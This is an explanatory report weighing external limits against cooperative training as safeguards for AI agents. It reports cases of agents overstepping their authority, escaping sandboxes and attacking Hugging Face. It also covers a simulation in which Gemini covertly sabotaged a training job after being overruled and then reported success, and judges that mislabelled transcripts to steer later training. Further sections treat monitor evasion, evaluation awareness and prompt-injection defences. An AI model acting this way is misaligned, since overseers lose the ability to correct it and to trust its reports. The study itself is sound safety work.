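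Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent act within its permissions from a decision to widen them. The agent can look up Alice's address in a company directory, but a request in a document to copy in Bob doesn't give it permission to do so, however relevant the document is to the task. By the same reasoning, the agent's ten complaints are evidence for the manager to weigh. She could check the shop's own records to see how many refunds the cap had really delayed.

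A strategic agent may also get wider permissions by choosing how to do the job. Zhou and Zhang imagine an agent preparing a report that could either process a set of approved records on the company's computer or retrieve a larger set and send it to an outside analysis service. Each permission requested for the second plan may be essential to it, so a reviewer who applied least privilege to that plan would grant them all. An agent that wanted the larger set of records could therefore get it by leaving out the first plan. Zhou and Zhang recommend first looking for a good enough plan that fits within the existing permissions, but if only the agent searches, the reviewer still depends on its honesty.

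### When agents write the software that limits them

Agents now write much of the software at the companies that build them, so it is unsafe to assume that people wrote the limits on those agents by hand. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, quotes an earlier estimate from an Anthropic spokesperson that Claude Code writes about 90% of its own code. Claude Code also controls which of Claude's actions need approval. Both figures cover entire codebases, so they don't show how much of the permission software Claude wrote or how closely people read it.

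Anthropic's engineers review what Claude writes, but the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If review time stayed the same, each line would get an eighth of the attention. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads each proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents and estimated that it would have caught about a third of them.

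That is useful for catching accidents but protects less well against a deliberate flaw, because those bugs were presumably mistakes that nobody tried to hide. The reviewer is also a Claude model, so if training gave the model that wrote the code a reason to weaken a limit, the reviewer might have the same reason.

Protecting an agent's permission check takes fairly little work. *How Agents Ask for Permission* notes that the code that enforces a policy is a relatively small part of any agent. People who can't read everything an agent writes could still write the permission check themselves, or read every line of it, and bar agents from changing it. They would also have to control the software that installs the check, since an agent that can replace the whole program could remove the check without editing its file.

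### Harm within permission

Even if the enforcement has no flaw, covers every route and is out of the agent's reach, the agent can still do anything the enforcement permits. Sharma and Grossman say their system "cannot ensure that the correct action is performed", only that each action falls within the permissions. They describe access control as "necessary but insufficient".

Some of this harm comes from permissions wider than the job requires. In Sharma and Grossman's system, a user might let an agent change a day's calendar to move one meeting. The permission lasts until somebody removes it, so the agent could later delete a different meeting on the same day. A permission that expired after one use would help, but somebody would have to decide when that was appropriate. Their system also has no simple way to permit only purchases below $200. Better software could fix both problems.

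Narrower permissions can't prevent every harmful action, because a permission check can distinguish two actions only if they differ in something it can read. Suppose a coding agent has to write the part of a program that decides who may see an invoice. It could write a correct version or one with a small error that shows some invoices to the wrong customers. The permission check can't distinguish the two, because in both cases the same agent writes text to the same file, as the owner asked. Sharma and Grossman write about calendars and flight bookings, but their argument applies even more strongly to faulty code.

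A careless agent sometimes writes faulty code too, but its errors fall more or less at random, and ordinary tests find many of them. A strategic agent could write excellent code for months and include one error in an important place that the tests don't cover. A reviewer who catches 95% of careless errors might catch far fewer deliberate ones.

Code written by an agent may also run later with permissions that the agent never had. For example, a company might deny its coding agent access to the live customer database, then install the agent's program on the server that manages that database. The program runs with the server's credentials, so the permission check that restricted the agent doesn't restrict the program.

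Advice works in a similar way, except that a person takes the action. Suppose a company's treasurer asks an agent to read three bids for a $2 million contract and recommend one. The agent needs permission only to read three files and write a memo. If it wants a particular supplier to win, it can dwell on the risks of the best bid and mention those of its favourite only in passing, and every statement in the memo could still be true. The treasurer then signs the contract on her own authority. No credential, spending cap or firewall could have blocked any of this, since the agent only read the bids and wrote the memo, as it was permitted to do.

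*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) similarly notes that an agent with legitimate access to sensitive records may retrieve more of them than it needs or pass them to an unsuitable tool. A check might help if somebody could specify in advance which records the task requires. This approach doesn't work for advice, because a company that could specify good advice in advance wouldn't need to ask for it.

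In the earlier notation, perfect enforcement shrinks *E* until it fits inside *P*. If *H* is the set of harmful actions, the agent can still take any action in both *H* and *P*. An owner can reduce that overlap by permitting less, but *P* also contains the useful work.

How well permissions limit the damage an agent can do depends on its job. The owner of a refund agent can calculate the most money the agent could lose within its permissions over a given period, and decide whether the shop could afford that. The owner of a coding agent or an adviser can't make a comparable calculation, because the damage depends on what the program later controls or what the reader decides to do. An agent with very few permissions can therefore be among the more dangerous if important people act on what it writes.

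### Ranking the limits

The table applies the four conditions to the main kinds of external limit, with the strongest first.

| Limit | Flaws in the enforcement | Routes around it | Changing it | Harm it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent access (no tool or credential for the action) | Almost nothing to get wrong | A forgotten key, or another agent | Somebody could grant access | None by that route |
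| Physical separation | Few parts, which people can inspect | Anything that people connect or carry across | Usually takes a person on site | Anything on the agent's own side |
| Scoped credential | The service may check too little | A broader credential | Somebody could widen the scope | Anything within the scope |
| Rate limit | Errors in counting | Actions that nobody counts | Somebody could raise it | Steady harm for as long as nobody notices |
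| Filter that judges content | Nobody can test every input | Channels without a filter | The agent writes what the filter reads | Anything that the filter misjudges |

Lack of access comes first because it leaves no permission decision to get wrong. If the agent can't reach any credential for deleting backups, neither clever wording nor a flawed permission check will produce one. The difficulty is making sure that the agent really lacks access. PocketOS never meant to give its agent the power to delete a volume, but the agent had it.

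Physical separation is nearly as strong. A backup on a disconnected disk in another building is safe from anything the agent does over the network, and an independent interlock can stop a machine regardless of what the software commands, as on the older Therac-20. Both have few parts, and people can test them directly. But people can also undermine them by plugging in the disk or following the agent's instructions to reset the interlock. After its agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, OpenAI said it was creating more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access. That moves its safeguards towards the top of the table, although a sandbox on a shared computer still relies on software to keep the agent inside.

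These two limits also stop the agent from doing any work that needs the missing access. Scoped credentials are the usual compromise. They rank lower because a service has to read each one and apply it correctly, and because the agent can still do harm inside the scope. A valid credential may also be out of date. Zhou and Zhang note that the owner may have withdrawn permission, or another agent may already have spent the whole budget, so the service needs a current record as well as a genuine credential.

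Rate limits rank below credentials because they limit the harm per hour, not the total. The refund agent described earlier could issue a burst of five refunds plus ten an hour, each of up to $200, so it could issue at most $25,000 between 12-hourly reviews. That figure assumed that the reviewer would notice wrongful refunds. A strategic agent would try to make them look like ordinary ones, and if it succeeded for a year, the same limits would allow about $17.5 million. A fixed annual budget would cap the total, but it might run out by December and block honest refunds. Delays also rely on a reviewer noticing the problem.

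Rate limits work much better when the harm requires volume. If an agent can send out only 1 gigabyte a day, copying a 1-terabyte database would take it nearly three years, which gives the owner many chances to notice. The same limit doesn't protect a list of passwords that fits in a single message.

Filters that judge content hold up least well against a strategic agent. A filter that looks for confidential information in outgoing messages has to recognise meaning, and there are countless ways to express the same fact. Testers can't list every possible input, so they can only estimate a filter's error rate from a sample they chose. The agent also writes the text that the filter judges. If the filter is a language model, the agent may be able to persuade it to let a message through, whereas it can't persuade a missing credential.

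Of the five limits, only a filter checks whether the code or advice is any good. The limits at the top of the table are strong because they don't depend on what the agent writes, but that also means they can't detect a biased memo. A second model might detect that the agent had described one supplier's risks at length and another's hardly at all. Both that model and the treasurer would probably do better if they read the three bids themselves.

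## Are today's agents reckless, strategic or something between?

A filter or reviewer that judges an agent's writing is much more useful if the agent isn't trying to fool it. Today's agents mostly misbehave to finish their current task, or to appear to have finished it. Some hide what they did, which is worse than carelessness. But outside staged tests, there is little evidence that agents pursue goals that outlast the task or wait for a good moment to act.

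### Forty-four incidents

The June 2026 copy of METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Twenty-five cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if somebody had applied it.

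That last finding partly reflects how METR found the cases, because an agent that had erased the evidence would be less likely to appear in the catalogue. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests of what models can do. After a quick review, METR picked them as the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 24 come from public documents that an AI agent searched, and companies shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the catalogue better evidence of what agents do unprompted. But it acknowledges that companies may have missed or kept quiet about much more severe incidents.

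The catalogue also can't provide a rate or a ranking. Nobody knows how many tasks the same agents completed without incident. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, which probably reflects what the companies publish more than how their models behave. METR sorted the cases into four tiers by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored each case within its tier, including seven from its own system card. Any bias in those scores would affect the order of cases within a tier more than the counts.

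METR collected these cases for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusions. Agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. They were strong at engineering work that is easy to check, and much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

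An agent can have a motive to break its limits without seeking long-term power. For example, it might start unauthorised copies of itself simply to get more help with a job. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to complete the task or appear to complete it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

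These conclusions describe models from February and March 2026, and METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Its more recent work on Anthropic does not repeat the four-company exercise. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though the reviewers say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions.

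The catalogue also predates the July attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR later found that the OpenAI agents involved had coordinated their plans and tried to keep them secret. That is more deliberate than mere carelessness. But OpenAI's first account was that the agents were trying to get the solutions to a cybersecurity test, which is not a long-term aim. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out what motivated such agents by rerunning the models and searching their training data for similar behaviour.

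### Agents at ordinary work

In March 2026, OpenAI described the results of monitoring the coding agents its own staff use. The blogger miclchen, who had help from Claude Opus 4.6, summarises them in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, which reviews the literature informally. A monitor running GPT-5.4 reviews each session, including the agent's written reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end and passes suspicious sessions to people. Over five months, it covered tens of millions of runs. The most common problems were circumventing restrictions, deception and concealing uncertainty, each in under 1% of traffic. Destructive actions and unauthorised data transfers were rare, and OpenAI saw no sabotage or scheming.

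Even a rate below 1% can mean many cases, since 0.5% of 20 million runs is 100,000. Only about 1,000 conversations triggered a more serious, moderate-level alert, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI intends for coherent scheming.

How much that zero proves depends on how good the monitor is. If it catches each case of scheming with probability *d*, independently, it misses all of *K* cases with probability

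(1 − *d*)ᴷ.

If *d* is 50%, the monitor would miss all of five cases only 3% of the time, so a count of zero makes five or more cases unlikely. But if *d* is 1%, it would have a 5% chance of missing all of about 300 cases. OpenAI says it can't confidently estimate how much the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees had reported, but those were presumably the blatant ones. It also scored perfectly on a test with planted sabotage, which OpenAI calls unrealistically easy in many ways.

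Monitoring coverage may also have fallen. In March, OpenAI put it at about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports METR's October estimate that only 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model qualified for monitoring. Both figures may be right, since they cover different models and dates, but coverage is lowest for the stronger models, where it matters most.

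*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from outside the AI companies, analysed 183,420 transcripts that people posted on X, as screenshots or shared links, between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 incidents, including agents that disregarded direct instructions, got around safeguards and lied to users. None was catastrophic. These agents were dealing with real users, so their behaviour was not the product of an artificial scenario.

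The 698 incidents each scored at least 5 out of 9 on the researchers' rubric, which covers more than scheming. The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be covert or misaligned without being both. An agent that openly ignored an instruction could therefore count. Dividing 698 by the number of transcripts gives 0.4%, but that isn't a failure rate, because the researchers searched for posts about scheming and people tend to post what surprises them.

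Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject can't easily explain the whole rise. Growing use of agents might explain much of the rest, since more people giving agents longer jobs would produce more incidents even if the agents behaved as before.

METR's catalogue, OpenAI's monitor and the posts on X can only record agents that somebody caught. If an agent successfully deceived a user, the user wouldn't know there was anything to post about.

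### What models do when researchers tempt them

Staged tests avoid that problem because researchers create the temptation and keep the whole record. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* on Anthropic's alignment blog, had models from six developers act as agents in simulated workplaces where they could do serious harm.

In one simulation, the model was the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The team was about to run a training job that would remove part of a model's ability to examine itself. The project's records showed that the agent had objected and the project lead had overruled it. In the clearest transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would restart it. Gemini secretly arranged for the job to run without the planned change, then reported a routine success. It admitted what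 it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs. But many of those ten overrode the team openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs. An agent that stops a job and tells everyone has exceeded its authority, but its owners can still correct it.

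The rates are rough because each model had only 20 runs. The 95% Wilson interval for Gemini's rate of covert sabotage is 34% to 74%, and a model with no cases in 20 runs might still sabotage covertly up to 16% of the time.

A second experiment isolates the motive better. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on moral grounds, such as a request to help run a surveillance system. The models had to label whether Sonnet had followed its instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, the researchers told the models that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to discourage such refusals in future models. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When they said instead that "compliant" transcripts would be used that way, its error rate fell to 16.7%, and Claude Opus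 4.8's fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

The transcripts were the same in both versions, so these models were changing their answers to influence the training of later models. Neither carelessness nor a wish for a good score explains that very well. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, largely because it then declined to give a label in the required form, which is a legitimate way to object. But when the researchers kept the original definition and offered an explicit option to decline, Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls and Opus 4.8 in 16.7%. This matters for a company that uses one model to check another, since the checker might misreport what it saw to prevent what an accurate report would lead to.

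Other harm in the tests came from obedience. In 13 of 20 runs of a simulated fraud, GPT-5.5 altered company records to hide evidence against the founder it was working for. That doesn't make the model strategic, because the founder came up with the plan.

The tests show that current models can act strategically and that some will under particular conditions, but not how often those conditions arise. Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for failures and refined the sabotage test mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version that would lead it to sabotage. They also chose refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, which may be why other developers' models mislabelled far fewer (GPT-5.5 did so in 11.1% of calls). Comparisons within one model are therefore much stronger evidence than comparisons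 between models.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

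Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. That is plausible, because an agent that has learned to persist can treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

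The press accounts give no rates, so it is hard to say how much worse the model was. But OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra, released weeks earlier, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. A new version can evidently lose an improvement made in the previous one.

### Agents that want to score well

An agent that goes out of scope to finish a task and then gives a flattering account of it doesn't fit "reckless" or "strategic" very well. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Alex Mallen describes a middle category, the fitness-seeking agent, which is motivated to do well in training and evaluation rather than to do what its developers intended. The simplest kind seeks a high reward on its current task. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tests and the overselling that Ryan Greenblatt described would both fit, although habits without that motive could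 produce the same behaviour.

A fitness-seeking agent needs to predict what its overseers will check. If a rule requires it to report problems, it will therefore comply when it expects someone to notice an omission, but may not otherwise. Mallen still thinks such agents are considerably safer than what he calls classic schemers, whose aims require control over the world's resources.

Fitness-seekers are often easy to satisfy. If an agent wants only a high score, its developers can simply give it one, so it has little to gain from a rebellion. Separate copies also want different things, because each cares about its own score, and one copy would report another's misconduct for a reward. People usually notice fitness-seekers, at least at first, because an agent that cares only about the current task can't wait for a better opportunity and doesn't mind if somebody discovers the cheating next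 month.

Developers may still not slow down, because the misbehaviour they notice might never alarm them enough. Some fitness-seekers are also less safe than others. One that wants its developers to keep deploying it has a reason to hide anything that might put them off, and Mallen says this kind comes closest to scheming.

The mislabelling experiment doesn't fit this category neatly, because the Claude judges gave a wrong label to protect behaviour they approved of. A judge that wanted a good score would normally have given the correct one. Some current models apparently have aims besides scoring well, at least in tests that elicit them.

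### How a short-sighted motive might become ambitious

Mallen argues that fitness-seeking may not last once developers deploy an agent, because one copy of the agent could take up an ambitious, long-term goal and then spread it to others.

The first step could happen in several ways. A copy might take up the goal by chance. Somebody might give it a very ambitious task that seems to justify large effects on the world. It might cover up a small failure, then have to hide the cover-up too, until being found out would be very damaging. Or it might realise after deployment that nobody is scoring it, so wanting a high score, which guided it in training, no longer helps it choose what to do. It would then have to decide what it wants instead, and Mallen thinks the result could be hard to predict.

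None of this has to be common. If one run in ten million produced such a goal, a company with 100 million runs would expect about ten such runs.

The second step depends on a copy having a long-term goal. Such a copy benefits from more helpers, so it has a reason to recruit other copies through shared memory files, messages or code, whereas a copy that wants a high score now has no reason to influence other copies' goals. Mallen's precedent is a period when a trait that had once been a fluke spread, and xAI's Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X.

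A goal spreading between copies resembles an epidemic. Suppose each affected copy passes the goal to *R* others on average. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and its average total size is 1/(1 − *R*), which is two copies when *R* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the goal can keep spreading. Fitness-seekers are selfish, which should lower *R*, because a copy that cares only about its own score could gain by reporting the recruiter. But they are also easy to satisfy, which might raise *R*, because the recruiter can promise them a reward for helping.

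Lynch and colleagues designed their sabotage test for another purpose, but it lends some support to the idea that an aim can pass through shared records. Gemini began each session with a simple prompt and only a minimal log of earlier events. It learned from old messages that it had supposedly objected to the training job. This history was invented, yet Gemini adopted the objections and acted on them. However, the researchers wrote the history to provoke a reaction, and one agent adopting a written objection is very different from a goal spreading through a company.

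Mallen calls his analysis speculative, and METR's search found no real agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Still, his argument is a good reason not to assume that an agent will keep its initial motives throughout deployment.

### Would anyone see the change?

Tests before deployment may miss a strategic agent, because it can behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested. The table shows how often researchers found models voicing that suspicion.

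| Model | Setting | Date | Suspected a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research's test scenarios | 2025 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary conversations with users | Reported 2026 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | Ordinary conversations with users | Reported 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The sabotage simulation | Summer 2026 | 60% (12 of 20) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | The sabotage simulation | Summer 2026 | 25% (5 of 20) |
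| Ten models from other developers | The sabotage simulation | Summer 2026 | 0–10% each |

The first three rates come from miclchen's summary and the rest from Lynch and colleagues. Rates from different settings aren't comparable. The two for ordinary conversations are false-alarm rates, since those models were talking to real users. A low rate is only weakly reassuring, because a model may suspect a test without saying so.

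Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. A post from March 2026 found that the open-weight model GLM-5 misbehaved much less when it said it was being tested. But Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the job about as often when it suspected a test (seven of 12 runs) as when it didn't (four of eight). Suspicion might even make behaviour worse if the model concludes that nothing is real. After GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated attacks on forbidden targets, the UK's AI Security Institute said that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the model, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

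More realistic tests help up to a point. The institute built a simulated coding environment that models could not reliably tell apart from its staff's real use of Claude Code. When asked, however, the models could still tell an alignment test from an ordinary task. An unusually good opportunity to misbehave is suspicious even in a realistic setting.

Monitoring of real work would therefore have to catch much of what tests miss. METR is fairly optimistic that it can for current models, because these models need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, and a monitor can read it. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

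That protection may be weakening. In a test of whether a model can complete a secret side task, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the task in its reasoning 26% of the time, whereas earlier models did so up to 74% of the time. It still evaded detection in only 18% of attempts with extended thinking, but in 46% with a fully hidden scratchpad. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, although OpenAI's tests found it better behaved. If both findings are right, it has become harder to check whether the model behaves as well in use as it did in tests.

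Companies have become quicker to notice agents that break out of their test environments. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face. When a different agent reached the internet during training on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An agent's goals might change without it breaking any boundary, so somebody would have to recognise the change from the agent's reasoning, which could be difficult for an AI monitor. METR used models similar to the ones involved to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the agents' reasoning often swayed the analysis.

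## How should effort be divided between the two kinds of safeguard?

Companies have to divide their effort without knowing whether an agent's motives have changed during deployment, because nobody can yet detect such changes reliably. This uncertainty is a good reason to start with external limits, though limits alone do little about a lot of ordinary harm.

### Why external limits should come first

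A credential that can't delete a volume stops both careless and strategic agents from deleting it, and an engineer can test it without trusting the agent. The test result still holds after the developer replaces the model.

An agent may lose good habits when it is upgraded. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at asking permission. If OpenAI had released it, customers who relied on the older model to ask would have lost that protection in a routine update, while a firewall would have worked as before.

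Limits also make it safer to learn how an agent behaves. If every deletion can be reversed for a month, a company can count how often its agent deletes the wrong thing and improve the instructions. Without that limit, the company may not discover the problem until it loses a database. Most companies can also narrow an access token's permissions in an afternoon, even though they can't retrain the model they use.

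All this assumes the limit meets the four conditions for holding against a strategic agent. A limit that doesn't, such as a firewall with a forgotten gap, may deserve less trust than a well-trained model.

### What limits leave to the agent

Most of the harm seen so far came from agents that were careless or tried to appear to have finished their task, and training can reduce that directly. In July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a long-running model after several incidents. It turned the failures into tests and trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. OpenAI reports that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But it also began monitoring whole sequences of actions at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from training.

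No policy can list every bad action in advance. Suppose an agent sends customers reminders about unpaid invoices, and a widow has just written to say that her husband, one of those customers, has died. The policy permits the reminder because nobody thought to write an exception for customers who have died. An agent that has read her email can hold the reminder back and tell somebody.

Sometimes only the agent has any sign that something is wrong. If it guesses which of two customers named J. Martin placed an order, the database receives the same valid command it would receive from an agent that knew.

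Alex Mallen discusses fitness-seeking agents, which aim to score well, in an essay for Redwood Research. He argues that safeguards designed for the worst case, an AI actively working against its developers, also protect against milder misalignment but don't help with sloppy work. An agent that hands in a shallow security review has broken no rules and accessed nothing it shouldn't have. Mallen calls the result "Potemkin work" because it looks good wherever somebody is likely to check. He worries most about AI safety research. It is harder to check than research that makes models more capable, so sloppiness could hold it back much more.

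Mallen suggests better grading as the remedy, especially late in training and on the work that matters most. An agent that is trying to score well should adapt quickly, since it mainly has to learn what now earns a good score. He acknowledges that an agent may also do poor work on hard-to-check tasks because it never had useful feedback on them. Better grading should help there too, but probably more slowly, because the agent would have to learn a skill.

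Anthropic similarly describes an agent's decision to stop and ask as a complement to permission systems and human oversight. In a February 2026 study that drew on 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the company encourages developers to train models to recognise their own uncertainty. It advises against requiring a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants policymakers to ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

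The study has some evidence that approving each step becomes impractical. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Still, Anthropic sells agents and would bear some of the cost of a stricter rule. Its evidence on how experienced users supervise comes almost entirely from software development, where, as it acknowledges, people can test and review work before releasing it. Its objection also doesn't apply to a law requiring approval only for irreversible actions. If these make up only 0.8% of actions, as the study estimated, such a law would hold up about one action in 125.

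### An illustrative break-even calculation

Suppose a company can afford only one new safeguard this year. A cooperative measure, such as training the agent to ask more often, would remove 60% of the risk from careless behaviour and none of the risk from strategic behaviour. An external limit would remove 40% of each. These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured them for a real deployment. Risk here means expected harm, which is the chance of an incident multiplied by its severity.

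Let *r* be the share of the total risk that comes from careless behaviour. The cooperative measure removes 0.6*r* of the total and the limit removes 0.4, so the cooperative measure is better when

0.6*r* > 0.4,

that is, when careless behaviour makes up more than two thirds of the risk. A strategic agent may find ways around the limit. If the limit removes only 20% of strategic risk, the condition becomes

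0.6*r* > 0.4*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*),

and the threshold falls to one half. In general, if the cooperative measure removes a fraction *k* of careless risk and the limit removes *m* of careless risk and *n* of strategic risk, the threshold is

*r* > *n*/(*k* − *m* + *n*).

This applies only if *k* is larger than *m*. Otherwise the limit is at least as good against careless behaviour, so the cooperative measure can't be the better choice.

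Counting incidents would be the wrong way to estimate *r*, because a strategic incident may cost far more than a careless one. Suppose the company expects 200 careless incidents a year at $5,000 each, a total of $1 million. It also faces a small chance each year of one strategic incident that would cost $100 million. The table shows how much expected harm each measure prevents in a year.

| Yearly chance of the strategic incident | Careless share of risk | Cooperative measure | Limit, 40% of both | Limit, 20% of strategic risk |
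|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | $600,000 | $440,000 | $420,000 |
| 0.5% | 67% | $600,000 | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| 1% | 50% | $600,000 | $800,000 | $600,000 |
| 5% | 17% | $600,000 | $2,400,000 | $1,400,000 |

If the chance of a strategic incident were 1% a year, the company could easily operate for decades and have thousands of careless incidents but no strategic one, even though strategic incidents would account for half of its risk.

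Nobody knows which row applies. If the company thinks there is an 80% chance that the first row is right and a 20% chance that the last one is, the stronger limit removes $832,000 of harm on average, compared with $600,000 for the cooperative measure. The average careless share is 76%, which is above two thirds and would wrongly favour the cooperative measure, because it ignores how much more total harm there is in the last row. A modest chance that agents are dangerous can therefore justify the stronger limit, even for somebody who thinks they probably aren't.

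Averages may also understate the importance of severe harm. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $100 million should pay extra to avoid that loss, and if it can't pay for the damage, other people will bear some of it. The blogger thezvi applies similar reasoning to OpenAI's training runs in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Some expected damage to others may be acceptable if its upper limit is well within what OpenAI can pay and OpenAI does pay, but unbounded damage may be very different.

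The calculation may underestimate cooperative measures by assuming that they remove no strategic risk. That assumption is right for a written instruction, which a strategic agent can ignore. But training might make an agent less likely to become strategic, as OpenAI and Apollo Research hoped when they trained models not to act covertly. If the training also removed 20% of strategic risk, it would remove more risk than the stronger limit whenever careless behaviour made up more than half of the total. A model's developer therefore has more reason to invest in cooperation than a company that uses the model, because developers can do this training and most of their customers can only write instructions.

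Most companies will want both kinds of safeguard. If the strategic incident has a 1% chance of happening and the two safeguards act independently, the stronger limit and the cooperative measure together would remove $1.16 million of the $2 million at risk. Adding the cooperative measure when the stronger limit is already in place is worth $360,000, and adding the limit when the cooperative measure is already in place is worth $560,000.

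### What limits cost in lost work

A limit that blocks harmful actions may block useful ones too. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that protects agents against planted instructions. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes a successor, explains that CaMeL divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's bill in the latest email. A privileged model plans the job without reading the email. A quarantined model reads the email and extracts the amount and the account number, but can't call any tools. The software labels both values as coming from an untrusted source, and a policy determines where values with that label may go.

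A policy that forbids payments to account numbers taken from emails blocks a forged bill, but it also blocks the plumber's real one. Allowing such payments may let the forged bill through. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that four independent systems had trouble with the same small group of cases, including payments made on a document's instructions. It calls this the semantic limit of defences that track where information came from.

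The same paper reports a rerun of CaMeL with its policy checks off and on. With the checks off and MiMo-v2.5 as the model, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far less useful work. The paper reports that its own system, RANDORI, achieves nearly perfect security with no loss of useful work, which would be a big improvement if other researchers can reproduce it.

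Some of the lost performance comes from poor documentation. CaMeL's planning model has to write a program that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs to know what form the output will take. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, found that the system needed this information in the tool descriptions to perform reasonably well. The paper describes adding it as a modest, one-time job. Speed is a separate problem. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences that only filter text or add instructions.

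A less drastic design may reduce useful work by less. *Bounded Agents* (2026) enforced limits on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing agents against planted instructions, and reported a loss of 8.6 percentage points in useful work. The researchers simulated a person who approved some of the blocked actions, so the figure leaves out the time that real approvals take. Millstone and colleagues measured a larger loss, about 18 points, with their proxy, but their policy was meant to block some of the requested work.

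Developers of the most capable models put more resources into safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. Tighter containment took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to research. Many jobs remained on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, partly to strengthen its research environments.

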